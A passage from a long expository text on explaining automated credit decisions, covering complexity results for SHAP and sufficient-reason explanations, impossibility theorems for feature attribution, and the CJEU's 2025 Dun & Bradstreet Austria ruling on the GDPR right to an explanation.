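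Rule lists, like the one that predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did, can be hard to explain too. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) covers decision trees, rule lists, unordered sets of rules, and groups of such models that vote. It reports that some explanations are harder to compute for rule sets than for trees, even though separate if-then rules look simpler. For rule lists and rule sets, the search is still hard when it is restricted to small changes, and there is probably no method much faster than trying the combinations. With 1,000 features, there are about 167 million ways to change up to three of them.

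Ordyniak and colleagues also give methods that are efficient when some quantity, such as the number of rules, is small, so a list of three rules is easy to explain.

These results show little about whether a person can understand the model. Computer scientists measure the time against the model's size, so finding the smallest change that alters the decision counts as tractable even for a tree with a million endings, which nobody could read. Barceló and colleagues propose their comparison as a formal stand-in for interpretability, not as the right definition. The comparison doesn't rank trees against linear models, since each is easier for one of the questions.

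### When exact Shapley values are tractable

SHAP scores are averages over 2ⁿ sets of features, so calculating them exactly needs a shortcut. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that when the features are independent, computing the scores is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as computing the model's average output. A polynomial-time shortcut therefore exists exactly for those models whose average output can be computed in polynomial time.

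One half of the proof uses the fact that the scores add up to the applicant's output minus the average output. Anyone who has the scores and the applicant's output can therefore work out the average. In the loan model, the scores add up to −3/8 and the applicant's output is 0, so the average output is 3/8.

The other half is cleverer. The Shapley formula weights a set of features only by its size, so it is enough to know, for each size k, the total vₖ of the average outputs over all sets of that size. Suppose a random person matches the applicant on a feature with probability p. Raise that probability to (p + z)/(1 + z), for some positive number z, and do the same for every feature. Then

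v₀ + z·v₁ + z²·v₂ + … + zⁿ·vₙ = (1 + z)ⁿ · (average output in the altered population)

For the refused applicant, p is 1/2 and the four totals are 3/8, 5/4, 1 and 0. With z = 1, each person in the population matches the applicant on each feature with probability 3/4. The model approves 21/64 of this population, and both sides of the equation equal 21/8. Repeating this with other values of z gives enough equations to solve for every total. To score a single feature, Van den Broeck and colleagues apply the method twice, fixing the feature at a different value each time. For a model with 30 features, each score then takes about 60 averages, whereas the formula itself sums over about half a billion sets.

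This helps only if the averages are quick to compute, as they are for linear regression, decision trees and forests that average the outputs of many trees. But computing exact SHAP values for logistic regression, a standard credit-scoring model that people can read directly, is #P-hard even if all cases are equally likely. The difficulty comes from the curve that turns the model's weighted sum into a probability. A bank can avoid it by explaining the weighted sum instead, since the shortcut for linear models works there.

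*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) shows that exact SHAP can also be computed efficiently for a wide family of logical circuits that includes decision trees. It also proves that exact SHAP is #P-hard for formulas made of alternative conditions, such as "approve if A and B, or if C and D". For these formulas, even approximating SHAP with a guaranteed relative error is intractable.

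Real features are not independent. SHAP can account for this by averaging only over people who share the applicant's fixed features, but the calculation then becomes hard for almost any model. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this even for a model that just outputs one of its features unchanged. Computing its exact scores is NP-hard under one of the simplest statistical descriptions of dependent features, and #P-hard over an ordinary dataset. TreeSHAP, the fast version for decision trees, had been published as a method for this kind of average, but their result means that no repair can make it compute those scores exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP.

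*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the computation required depends heavily on how the missing features are filled in. If they come from a random person in the data, regardless of the fixed features, exact scores take polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and forests that average their trees' outputs. The same is true if they come from a single reference profile, as in the Wells Fargo procedure for refusal letters. Exact scores are therefore practical to compute for these models if the lender accepts querying them about people who could not exist, as users of SHAP software usually do already.

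Exact feature scores are hard to compute for forests whose trees vote on a decision, in every version of the score. Marzouk and colleagues prove this by turning a formula with m conditions into a forest with one tree per condition and m − 1 trees that always vote no, so "yes" wins only if all m conditions hold. Each of the m trees also requires the same extra feature to be present. In the version with a reference profile, that feature's score is above zero exactly when some combination of the other features meets every condition, so checking whether the score is positive solves satisfiability. A forest that averages its trees' outputs has no such threshold, and a computer can score its trees one at a time and add up the results.

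Exact SHAP is intractable for neural networks, even with a single reference profile, except for some restricted designs. According to *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), it is tractable for binarized networks, whose internal values are limited to two options, if width and connection density stay fixed, however large the network is otherwise.

### One decision can be harder than the whole model

An explanation guaranteed to hold in every case often has to list many features, so researchers have also studied weaker guarantees. A lender, for example, might accept a reason that makes refusal 95 percent likely. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) brings strict and weaker guarantees into one framework. The framework covers both sufficient reasons and contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that alter the output when changed, and it applies to single decisions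 and to whole models.

Weakening the guarantee makes single decisions harder to explain. In the loan model, 5/8 of all possible applicants are refused, but only 1/4 of those with a high income are. Adding a high income to the reason therefore makes refusal less likely, and a method that adds or drops one feature at a time can reach the wrong answer. This can't happen with a strict guarantee, because adding a feature to a set that guarantees refusal leaves the guarantee intact.

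To explain the whole model, Bassan and colleagues calculate, for each person, the probability that someone with the same values for the fixed features gets the same output, then average these probabilities over everyone. Fixing another feature can never lower this average. In the loan model, it is 0.53 with nothing fixed, 0.81 with income fixed, 0.875 with income and the account fixed, and 1 with all three features fixed. If 0.8 is high enough, a computer can start with all three features and repeatedly drop the one whose removal lowers the average least, as long as the average stays at or above 0.8. It ends up with income alone.

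Bassan and colleagues prove that this method runs in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, if the average is taken over a dataset. It finds a reason that can't be shortened by dropping a feature. The same task is NP-hard for a single decision of a network or a voting forest. Finding the smallest possible reason for a single decision is harder still, because no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within any fixed multiple of the smallest size.

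This seems to contradict the main attraction of post hoc explanation, which is that explaining one decision is easier than explaining all of them. But the global reason only has to be right on average over a dataset, and it can be useless to the person asking. For example, "income" summarises the loan model fairly well, but it doesn't explain the refusal to an applicant whose income is already high. An auditor can use such a summary to see what a model mostly relies on, but it doesn't replace the explanation in a refusal letter.

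### Additive models and their interactions

If neural networks in general are too hard to explain exactly, one option is to build networks that are easier to explain. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) studies models that compute a separate function of each feature, add up the results, and decide by whether the total passes a threshold. The points version of the loan model is a simple example. In a neural additive model, each function is a small neural network, so the effect of income on the total can follow any curve.

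The method for linear models also works for these models. It calculates how far each feature could move the total towards the opposite decision, sorts the features by that amount, and fixes the most influential ones until the rest can't change the outcome. This takes one or more calls per feature to a verifier, a program that proves limits on what a network can output.

Purely additive models can't represent interactions, such as a penalty that applies only when a short credit history is combined with heavy use of credit. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that when interactions are allowed, finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for networks in general, even if no function combines more than a fixed number of features.

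They also found two ways around this. One is to ask for a stronger guarantee. Suppose a model approves when its total is at least zero, and two of its functions share a feature. When the shared feature is 0, the functions contribute −2 and 3. When it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the shared feature doesn't affect the decision. The stronger guarantee must hold even if each function has its own copy of the feature and the copies take different values. The total could then be as low as −2 − 2 = −4, so a method based on this guarantee would keep the feature in the explanation. Each function can be analysed separately, but the explanations, though always valid, may be longer than necessary.

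The other way is to limit how the interactions overlap. If features interact only within small, separate groups, treating each group as a unit makes the model additive again, and the method finds the true smallest reason.

In both cases, "tractable" has a weaker meaning than usual. Refaeli and colleagues need a linear rather than exponential number of calls to solvers, but each call must solve an NP-hard problem. The smaller number of calls matters in practice because solvers for these problems have improved a great deal.

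Their experiments compare the methods with a common approach that starts from all features and drops any that a verifier shows to be unnecessary. That approach can stop before it finds the smallest explanation. For example, an applicant might have a low income, a missed payment and a new account. If the approach drops income first, the other two features still guarantee refusal. It then can't drop either of them, even though low income alone would have been enough.

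On the German credit dataset, the method for separate groups gave reasons that used 31 percent of the features on average, and it took about three and a half minutes per decision. Two versions of the usual approach used 66 and 55 percent of the features and took 51 and 27 minutes. On home-equity loan data, the method for separate groups used 21 percent of the features and took about 12 minutes. The method with the stronger guarantee was also usually fast, but its reasons were the shortest on only four of nine datasets.

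In the main experiments, the other features could move only a small distance from the applicant's values, and a refusal letter giving these reasons would have to mention that restriction. The reason "missed payment and new account" would then cover slightly different incomes but not a much higher one.

### The explanation game

A more hopeful result came in 2020 from the statistician David Watson and Floridi, who had led the work on the principle of explicability. *The Explanation Game* describes an idealised game in which Alice wants to understand a prediction and Bob, who can query the model freely, helps her. Their procedure converges on an optimal explanation and, under certain conditions, does so in polynomial time.

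Bob first translates the model's features into terms Alice understands, such as edges and curves instead of pixels. He then trains a simple model, perhaps a linear formula or a rule list, to imitate the original near her case. Alice asks him what-if questions until she can predict his answers. Watson and Floridi then score the explanation on accuracy (how well Bob's model matches the original), simplicity (how well Alice has learned Bob's model), and relevance (how much the explanation helps her decide what to do).

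One example of relevance is a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. Alice is black and poor, and the bank tells her it rejected her because of her finances. "Because of your race" would be just as accurate and simple. Suppose suing the bank is worth 5 to her if race was the reason and −1 if wealth was. If the bank's explanation leaves her 90 percent sure the reason was wealth, suing has an expected value of −0.4 and she does not sue. If she is 90 percent sure it was race, the expected value is 4.4. The explanation about race therefore ranks higher in the game, whereas LIME, SHAP and the usual search for counterfactuals take no account of what the applicant wants to do.

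Convergence requires three conditions:

- Alice and Bob choose their models from families of limited flexibility (technically, of finite VC dimension), so that their measured errors approach the true ones as they collect more answers.
- Each "what if" question in Bob's simplified terms has a single answer that the data can determine.
- Alice is perfectly rational and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.

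If these conditions hold, the players almost surely reach a set of explanations whose accuracy, simplicity or relevance they can't improve without making one of the other two worse. Watson and Floridi point out that every explanation in the set may still be too inaccurate or too complicated for Alice to accept, in which case she must lower her standards or start again with different inputs.

The polynomial time is also conditional on every step in a round taking polynomial time. Watson and Floridi name only Bob's translation as a possible NP-hard step, since there are 2ᵖ possible subsets of p features, and they say he needs a principled way to narrow the choice. There seem to be other hard steps, since Bob may use a rule list, and finding the most accurate one is itself a hard search problem.

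The game therefore doesn't conflict with the hardness results. If Alice insists on the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's decision, Bob must carry out a Σ₂ᵖ-hard step, and the condition for polynomial time fails. If she accepts the best straight line near her case, Bob can fit it quickly, but she gets an approximation that depends on the choices of width and background data.

### What worst-case results leave open

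A hardness proof concerns how computing time grows across all models of a certain kind, including artificial ones that encode logical puzzles, so it doesn't rule out an exact answer for one lender's model. The 20 features of the German credit dataset form about a million sets, few enough for a computer to check them all. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard software checked them all for a small neural network in about nine seconds per case.

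An approximate score may also be enough. To estimate a feature's Shapley score, an examiner can draw a random order of the features and a random person from the background data, then record how much the output changes when the feature is added to those before it. For outputs between 0 and 1, averaging about 4,240 such draws gives a score within 0.05 of the exact one with 99 percent probability, regardless of the number of features. The proofs against approximation concern relative error, so they don't contradict this result. But a margin of 0.05 is useless for a score of 0.001, and it can reverse the ranking of two features with nearly equal scores, which matters for a refusal letter.

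Boetius and colleagues show that exact scores can sometimes be computed even when there are too many sets of features to check each one. Their algorithm uses a verifier to put upper and lower limits on the network's output across a group of feature sets. If the limits meet, it handles the group in one step. If they don't, it splits the group into sets that include a particular feature and sets that don't, then tries again. A user can stop it at any time and still have limits guaranteed to contain the true score.

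For an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 squares, one algorithm computed exact scores for every square in 34 seconds, although the squares form more than 10¹⁹ sets. This was possible because the network's output was constant across large numbers of these sets. On tables of data, the algorithm found exact scores for up to 25 features, while the standard software ran out of memory above 20. For a dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to get within 10 percent of the network's output. On three other datasets, all with fewer than 60 features, it couldn't produce useful limits in the ten minutes allowed. The number of features doesn't determine how long the calculation will take, so an examiner may have to run it to find out whether it finishes.

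## Theorems on what feature scores cannot tell

Even with exact SHAP scores, an applicant may be unable to tell whether a higher income would help, because two models that treat higher incomes in opposite ways can have identical scores. More computing power can't fix this, since the scores don't contain the missing information. Researchers have also proved limits on feature rankings meant to remain valid after retraining, and on explanations that are simpler than the model.

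### Would a higher income help?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat reading a feature's score as a statistical test. The user has two descriptions of how the model behaves near one case, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and has to choose between them from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the model on which the user's rule does worst. A user who tosses a coin gets 1/2 for each, and one who always picks the first description gets 1 and 0. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores beats this kind of guessing:

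specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

It applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for a case add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output over the background data, which Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. In symbols:

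complete: φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

linear: if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then φⱼ is the score that xⱼ gets from fⱼ alone

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference case to the actual one.

The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. For such a model, the two properties imply that the feature's score equals the model's output for the applicant minus its average output. The average includes people very unlike the applicant, so changing the model's outputs for those people changes the score, even if its outputs for people similar to the applicant stay the same.

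For example, two models might use only income to assess an applicant who earns £40,000. Between £35,000 and £45,000, model A's approval score rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 and model B's falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.4, so both give this applicant 0.5. If a fifth of the bank's customers are spread evenly over that range, both models average 0.5 for them. If both also average 0.25 for everyone else, the overall average is 0.3. Income's feature score is then 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 under either model, even though a raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B. If the models averaged 0.75 for everyone else, the feature score would be −0.2, even though both would still treat people like the applicant the same way as before.

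The theorem assumes that features have more than a few possible values, that the background data include someone outside the range in question, and that the class of models is flexible enough to include ones like A and B. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not. For a linear model, the scores do contain the answer, because dividing a feature's score by the difference between its value and its average gives the feature's weight.

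The small loan model has only yes/no features, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but its scores can mislead in the same way. Income scored +5/24 for the applicant with a missed payment and a new account, although the model refuses that applicant at any income. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of the opposite error, where the only feature that matters for the prediction gets a SHAP score of zero. One of these examples has a smoothly varying output.

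A made-up bank fee shows how this can happen. Customers who pay by direct debit pay £1 a month, whatever account they hold. Other customers pay £4 with a basic account and nothing with a premium one. If all four kinds of customer are equally common, the average fee is £1.50. For a customer with a direct debit and a premium account, adding the direct debit first moves the expected fee from £1.50 to £1, while adding it after the account moves the fee from £0.50 to £1. The two effects cancel, so the direct debit scores zero and the account scores −£0.50. Yet the direct debit alone determines this customer's fee, and switching accounts would not change it.

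Bilodeau and colleagues use very simple curves, such as f(x) = ax² − x, to partly answer the objection that a theorem about the worst model in a class needn't apply to typical ones. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1, so the output is rising whenever a is above 1/2. If the background values are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the score is a/4 − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. The score therefore has the wrong sign when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens about 31 percent of the time if a is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

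They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (one of credit approvals) and three of images. For a sample of test cases, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They then tried to predict from the scores whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether changing it made the output vary more than it did for 80 percent of other features. Scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the case itself) did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

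The gradient does well on small changes because it doesn't depend on people with very different feature values. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, it can be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a feature. But the gradient at £40,000 may not indicate what happens at £50,000.

Their remedy is to decide exactly what the user wants to know and then query the model about that. To find out whether a raise would help, the bank can enter the same applicant with a higher income. For the question of whether a feature affects the output at all, they also give a guarantee. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, the feature can move by up to δ, and a change of ε in the output is large enough to matter. Then a test with n random queries never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

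1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries find the effect 92 percent of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. Those queries would take only 20 seconds at a millisecond each, but an applicant who has only the scores in a letter can't query the model.

### Two records of the same fact

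Feature scores can also change when the bank retrains its model. Suppose the bank gets each applicant's payment record from two credit bureaus, whose files nearly always agree. Training might produce a model that uses only the first bureau's record or only the second's. The two models would be equally accurate and make almost the same decisions, but the most important feature in one would have no effect on the other.

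Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a single ranking of features could be right for both. They write φⱼ(f) for the overall importance of feature j in model f, such as the average size of its SHAP scores, and they want the ranking to be

- **faithful:** it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f);
- **stable:** it is the same for every model that training might produce;
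- **complete:** for any two features, it puts one above the other.

("Complete" here has nothing to do with scores adding up. Caraker and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but this is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

Caraker and colleagues assume that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model f with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and another model f′ with φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). They call this the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon set of equally good models. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one bureau's record first, and a stable one must do so for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, and this core result needed no further assumptions. The check also exposed two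 contradictions in the axioms they had first written for their wider theory.

The proof takes four lines. Its assumption holds when two features are interchangeable in the population and the training method favours neither. Swapping their roles in a model then gives an equally accurate model with the importances swapped, so each feature ranks higher half the time.

Correlation between two features is not enough on its own to make their order unstable, although the paper's subtitle suggests that it is. On a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order between training runs 48 percent of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, did so only 2 percent of the time, because one of the two clearly mattered more. On 32,581 loans from the American lender Lending Club, none of the correlated pairs had an unstable order. Still, 52 of 77 public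 datasets had at least one correlated pair whose order reversed in more than a tenth of the runs.

How lopsided the scores become depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the first tree uses one bureau's record, it captures most of the information the two records share, so later trees gain little from the other. In an idealised version, the first record's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 that factor is 5.3, though the researchers measured only about 2 for the simplest trees. A random forest trains its trees separately, so importance evens out between the two records as the number of trees grows.

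The effect can be large for refusal letters. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five overlapping income features, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models on them. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given would have depended on which model the bank used.

A bank can deal with this conflict in several ways, each with a drawback. It can give up stability and report the ranking for the model it actually uses, with a warning that retraining may change it. Or it can give up completeness, the option Caraker and colleagues favour. Their method, DASH, averages the importances over many separately trained models and reports a tie when two features are too close to separate. A letter might then give income and debt-to-income ratio as joint main reasons. Removing one of the duplicate features also works, but it changes the model. A version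 of SHAP that takes correlation into account fills in missing features from people who share the applicant's known ones, but this doesn't help when the two features have equal effects.

Averaging requires training many models. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut reversals from 19 percent to 4 percent. For the two tumour measurements, reversals fell only from 45 to 30 percent. They reached zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50 in total, so that result probably comes from comparing an average with itself.

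The average also describes models that nobody is using. Suppose the bank's model reads only the first bureau's record, and that record wrongly shows a missed payment. DASH would give the two bureaus equal importance, and an applicant who asked only the second for a correction would gain nothing. Caraker and colleagues accept that their method explains what training tends to produce, and they recommend using the single model's scores to debug a deployed model. Stability therefore seems the right property to give up in a refusal letter, because the reasons ought to change if the bank retrains its model and the new one relies on a different record.

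The same distinction matters for their warning about discrimination audits. They prove that an audit based on one model's SHAP scores is a coin flip when it compares two correlated, equally important features, one of which stands in for race. But the randomness comes from training, so two auditors who compute exact scores for the same deployed model by the same method will get the same result. That result would mislead them only if they used it to draw conclusions about the next version of the model.

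### When an explanation is simpler than the model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a formal version of Rudin's argument that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes f. An explanation is a function g that gives an output for every case, as the model does. The theorem is

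if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one case x

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. If g matched f in every case, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

This follows almost directly from the definitions. K depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, not on the length of the formula used to compute them, so two functions with different complexities must disagree on at least one input. The theorem also doesn't show that neural networks are beyond explanation. A network with a million weights might compute only the small loan rule, in which case its complexity is that of the rule and a one-line explanation could be perfect. There is no general way to test whether a network is this simple, because no program can compute K for every function.

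The theorem also leaves open how large the errors are. Rao's lower bound on the worst error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a model that approves or refuses, this means at least one wrong decision. For a model that outputs a probability, two outputs can be as close as you like, so the bound is zero. Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can follow and negligible error together. But the theorem shows only that the error can't be zero, not that it must be more than negligible.

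Rao's result about random models is more informative. The counting argument showed that almost no model with 20 yes/no features and two outputs has a complete one-page description. Rao's proof shows that almost none has even a roughly accurate one. The chance that a given page matches a randomly chosen model on at least three quarters of the cases is at most e^(−131,072). Multiplying this by the number of possible pages gives an upper limit on the chance that any page matches that well, and the limit is still less than one in 2^165,000. So practically every such model disagrees with every one-page explanation on more than a quarter of its cases.

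Rao states this result for too wide a range, which includes explanations almost as long as a full table of the model's outputs. Someone who copies three quarters of the table and guesses the rest will be right about seven eighths of the time. But the proof works for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length. In any case, models trained on real data are far from random.

For models whose output changes smoothly, Rao divides the range of each feature into steps and lists one output for each cell of the resulting grid. Ten steps per feature make 100 cells with two features and 10²⁰ with twenty. Far fewer cells are enough if real cases occupy only a small part of that space because the features vary together. The grid shows how long an explanation might have to be, but a particular model may need a much shorter one. Rao also states a minimum error for short explanations of any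 smooth function, but this can't be right as stated, because f(x) = x₁ is smooth and can be described exactly in a few characters.

Whether an error in an explanation matters depends on who is asking. If an explanation is wrong only for combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year-old account, no applicant would notice. A probability that is off by 0.001 is harmless unless the applicant is right at the cut-off. But the people who ask for explanations are not a random sample of applicants. "The bank approves people with high incomes" is wrong for one in eight of the possible applicants to the small loan model, but for one in five of those it refuses. Oh's defence of simplified explanations requires users to know where the simplification is wrong, and a proof that it is wrong somewhere doesn't help them find out where.

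### Explanations the theorems leave untouched

None of the three theorems applies to counterfactual explanations. "You would have got the loan with a clean payment record" describes what the bank's model does with one altered applicant. Nobody has to infer the effect of a change from a score, and the statement doesn't rank features or make claims about other cases. It may not hold after the bank retrains the model, but it was true of the decision it explains.

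Sufficient reasons can also be short without ever being wrong, even though they cover many people, because they can leave out the difficult cases. "Anyone with a missed payment and a new account is refused" settles two of the eight possible cases in the loan model and leaves the other six open. Rao's explanations must give an output for every case, so if they are too simple they have to be wrong somewhere. Computing the shortest sufficient reason may still take far too long for a large network.

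A published rule list is also unaffected by Rao's theorem, because the list is both the model and the explanation. The bank might have chosen another list that ranks the features differently, but applicants can see which one it uses.

Feature scores still correctly divide the gap between an applicant's output and the average output among the features. But a score of +0.2 for income does not show that earning more would raise the applicant's output.

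## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

A customer who receives an unhelpful explanation can sometimes go to court for a better one. The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated CK's finances as too weak. CK wanted to know how the company had reached that result. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that she had a right to an explanation.

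CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers had argued for years over whether that phrase covers an explanation of a particular decision.

### A dispute about one phrase

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The binding rules on automated decisions do not use the word "explanation", and only recital 71, part of the preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision. Recitals help judges interpret a law but create no rights by themselves.

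Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the law gave people much less. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision, and explaining in advance from explaining afterwards. A bank can tell applicants at any time that its loan model considers income, payment record and the age of the account, but it can explain why it refused a particular applicant only after the refusal.

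Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR use the same phrase about "logic" as Article 15, but they cover what companies must tell people when obtaining their data. There is usually no decision to explain at that point, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi inferred that the phrase means a general description of the system, in Article 15 as well. They also pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital.

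Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the phrase does create such a right, because information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also rejected the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a single decision, since a trained model normally gives the same output for the same input. Someone who knows the rule and the applicant's details can therefore work out why the bank refused. This holds for the small loan model, but an applicant who had every weight of a large neural network could still learn nothing about the refusal.

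National courts and regulators also differed. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only how much each factor counted across all cases, which is a global explanation, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. An adviser to the CJEU thought people should also get the reasons for their own result.

In a 2023 case, the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for not telling an applicant why it had refused them a credit card. The bank had collected the applicant's income, occupation and other details through an online form, and its algorithm had refused the card without giving reasons. The applicant had a regular high income and a good credit score elsewhere. When the applicant asked about the refusal, the bank gave only general information about its scoring. The authority reasoned that people can't sensibly contest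 a refusal without knowing the specific reasons for it.

### An explanation that contradicted the decision

The Austrian data protection authority had earlier ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment of CK, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the judges did not think this allowed her to understand her score.

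That ruling became final, but the city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused. The council decided that the company had met its duty, although the company had told CK nothing more since the ruling. CK then sued the council in Vienna's administrative court.

The Vienna court found clear signs that the company's explanation was false. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Equal weighting doesn't explain that gap. Suppose CK had scored 80, 85 and 90 out of 100 on three factors, and the company averaged them to get 85. If the operator then received a report that she was not creditworthy, the company must have used other data, another formula or a very strict pass mark.

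The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to disclose at least four things:

- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given CK for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

For the points version of the small loan model, the bank would disclose a short list: the points for each feature, the pass mark, and what counts as a "high" income and an "old" account. The refused applicant could then check the result by hand.

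The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then test whether the company had described its real rule. If two people with the same data had different scores, the description would be missing something. But the list would also contain other people's information.

In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the company had to disclose and whether CK had to be able to verify it. It also asked what should happen when an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU suspended the case while it decided another, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Górski explains that the CJEU interpreted "solely automated" broadly in that judgment, so that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.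 Otherwise an agency could argue that it had only produced the score and someone else had made the decision.

### What the Court required

The Court started with the wording, which differs between languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of "meaningful" are closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish to "important". The Court treated these meanings as complementary and also required the information to be intelligible.

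Like Selbst and Powles, the Court argued mainly from the purpose of the right to an explanation. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. This covers how the mechanism works and what it produced in her case, so a general description written before anyone had assessed her would not be enough.

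Merely handing over a complex formula would not be enough either, nor would a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's second item therefore could not serve as the whole explanation. But the company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. The Court objects to *complex* formulas, so a bank with a short points rule could probably publish the rule with brief guidance. A company with a large neural network will need some kind of summary, which in practice means a post hoc explanation.

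The Court suggested that, for credit profiles, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This comes close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, and Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, reads the judgment as accepting that method as a possible explanation. A consumer-law blog post, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), treats such information as compulsory, but the judgment leaves the Vienna court to decide whether it is suitable.

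A single counterfactual would probably not be enough, because people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". If the bank tells the refused loan applicant only that an older account would have got them the loan, it reveals one of three features. A better letter would list income, payment record and account age, and say that either a clean record or an older account would have changed the result as long as income stayed high.

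SHAP scores would name the features too, but they don't reliably show how changing a feature would affect the decision. LIME's coefficients belong to a second formula that the bank did not use in its decision. A judge might still accept the coefficients as a summary if the bank showed that they matched the model's behaviour near the applicant. The judgment contains no test of how close the match must be.

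The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached its real assessment of CK and why that differed from the one it described to her. If it simply failed to give her the profile it had prepared for the operator, she can demand that profile as part of her personal data. She also has the right to see her data and check them for errors, whatever explanation she receives.

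The Court did not adopt the expert's view that CK must receive other people's scores, so she may have no way to test the explanation herself. The CJEU notes in its press release that it interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so the Vienna court must decide what the company has to tell her.

### Weighing a trade secret

Austrian law had a general rule that people could not see their data if this would compromise a company's trade secrets. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a rule, because someone has to weigh the person's interests against the company's in each case. A company that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Protecting a secret may justify withholding some information, but the company should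 not withhold all of it.

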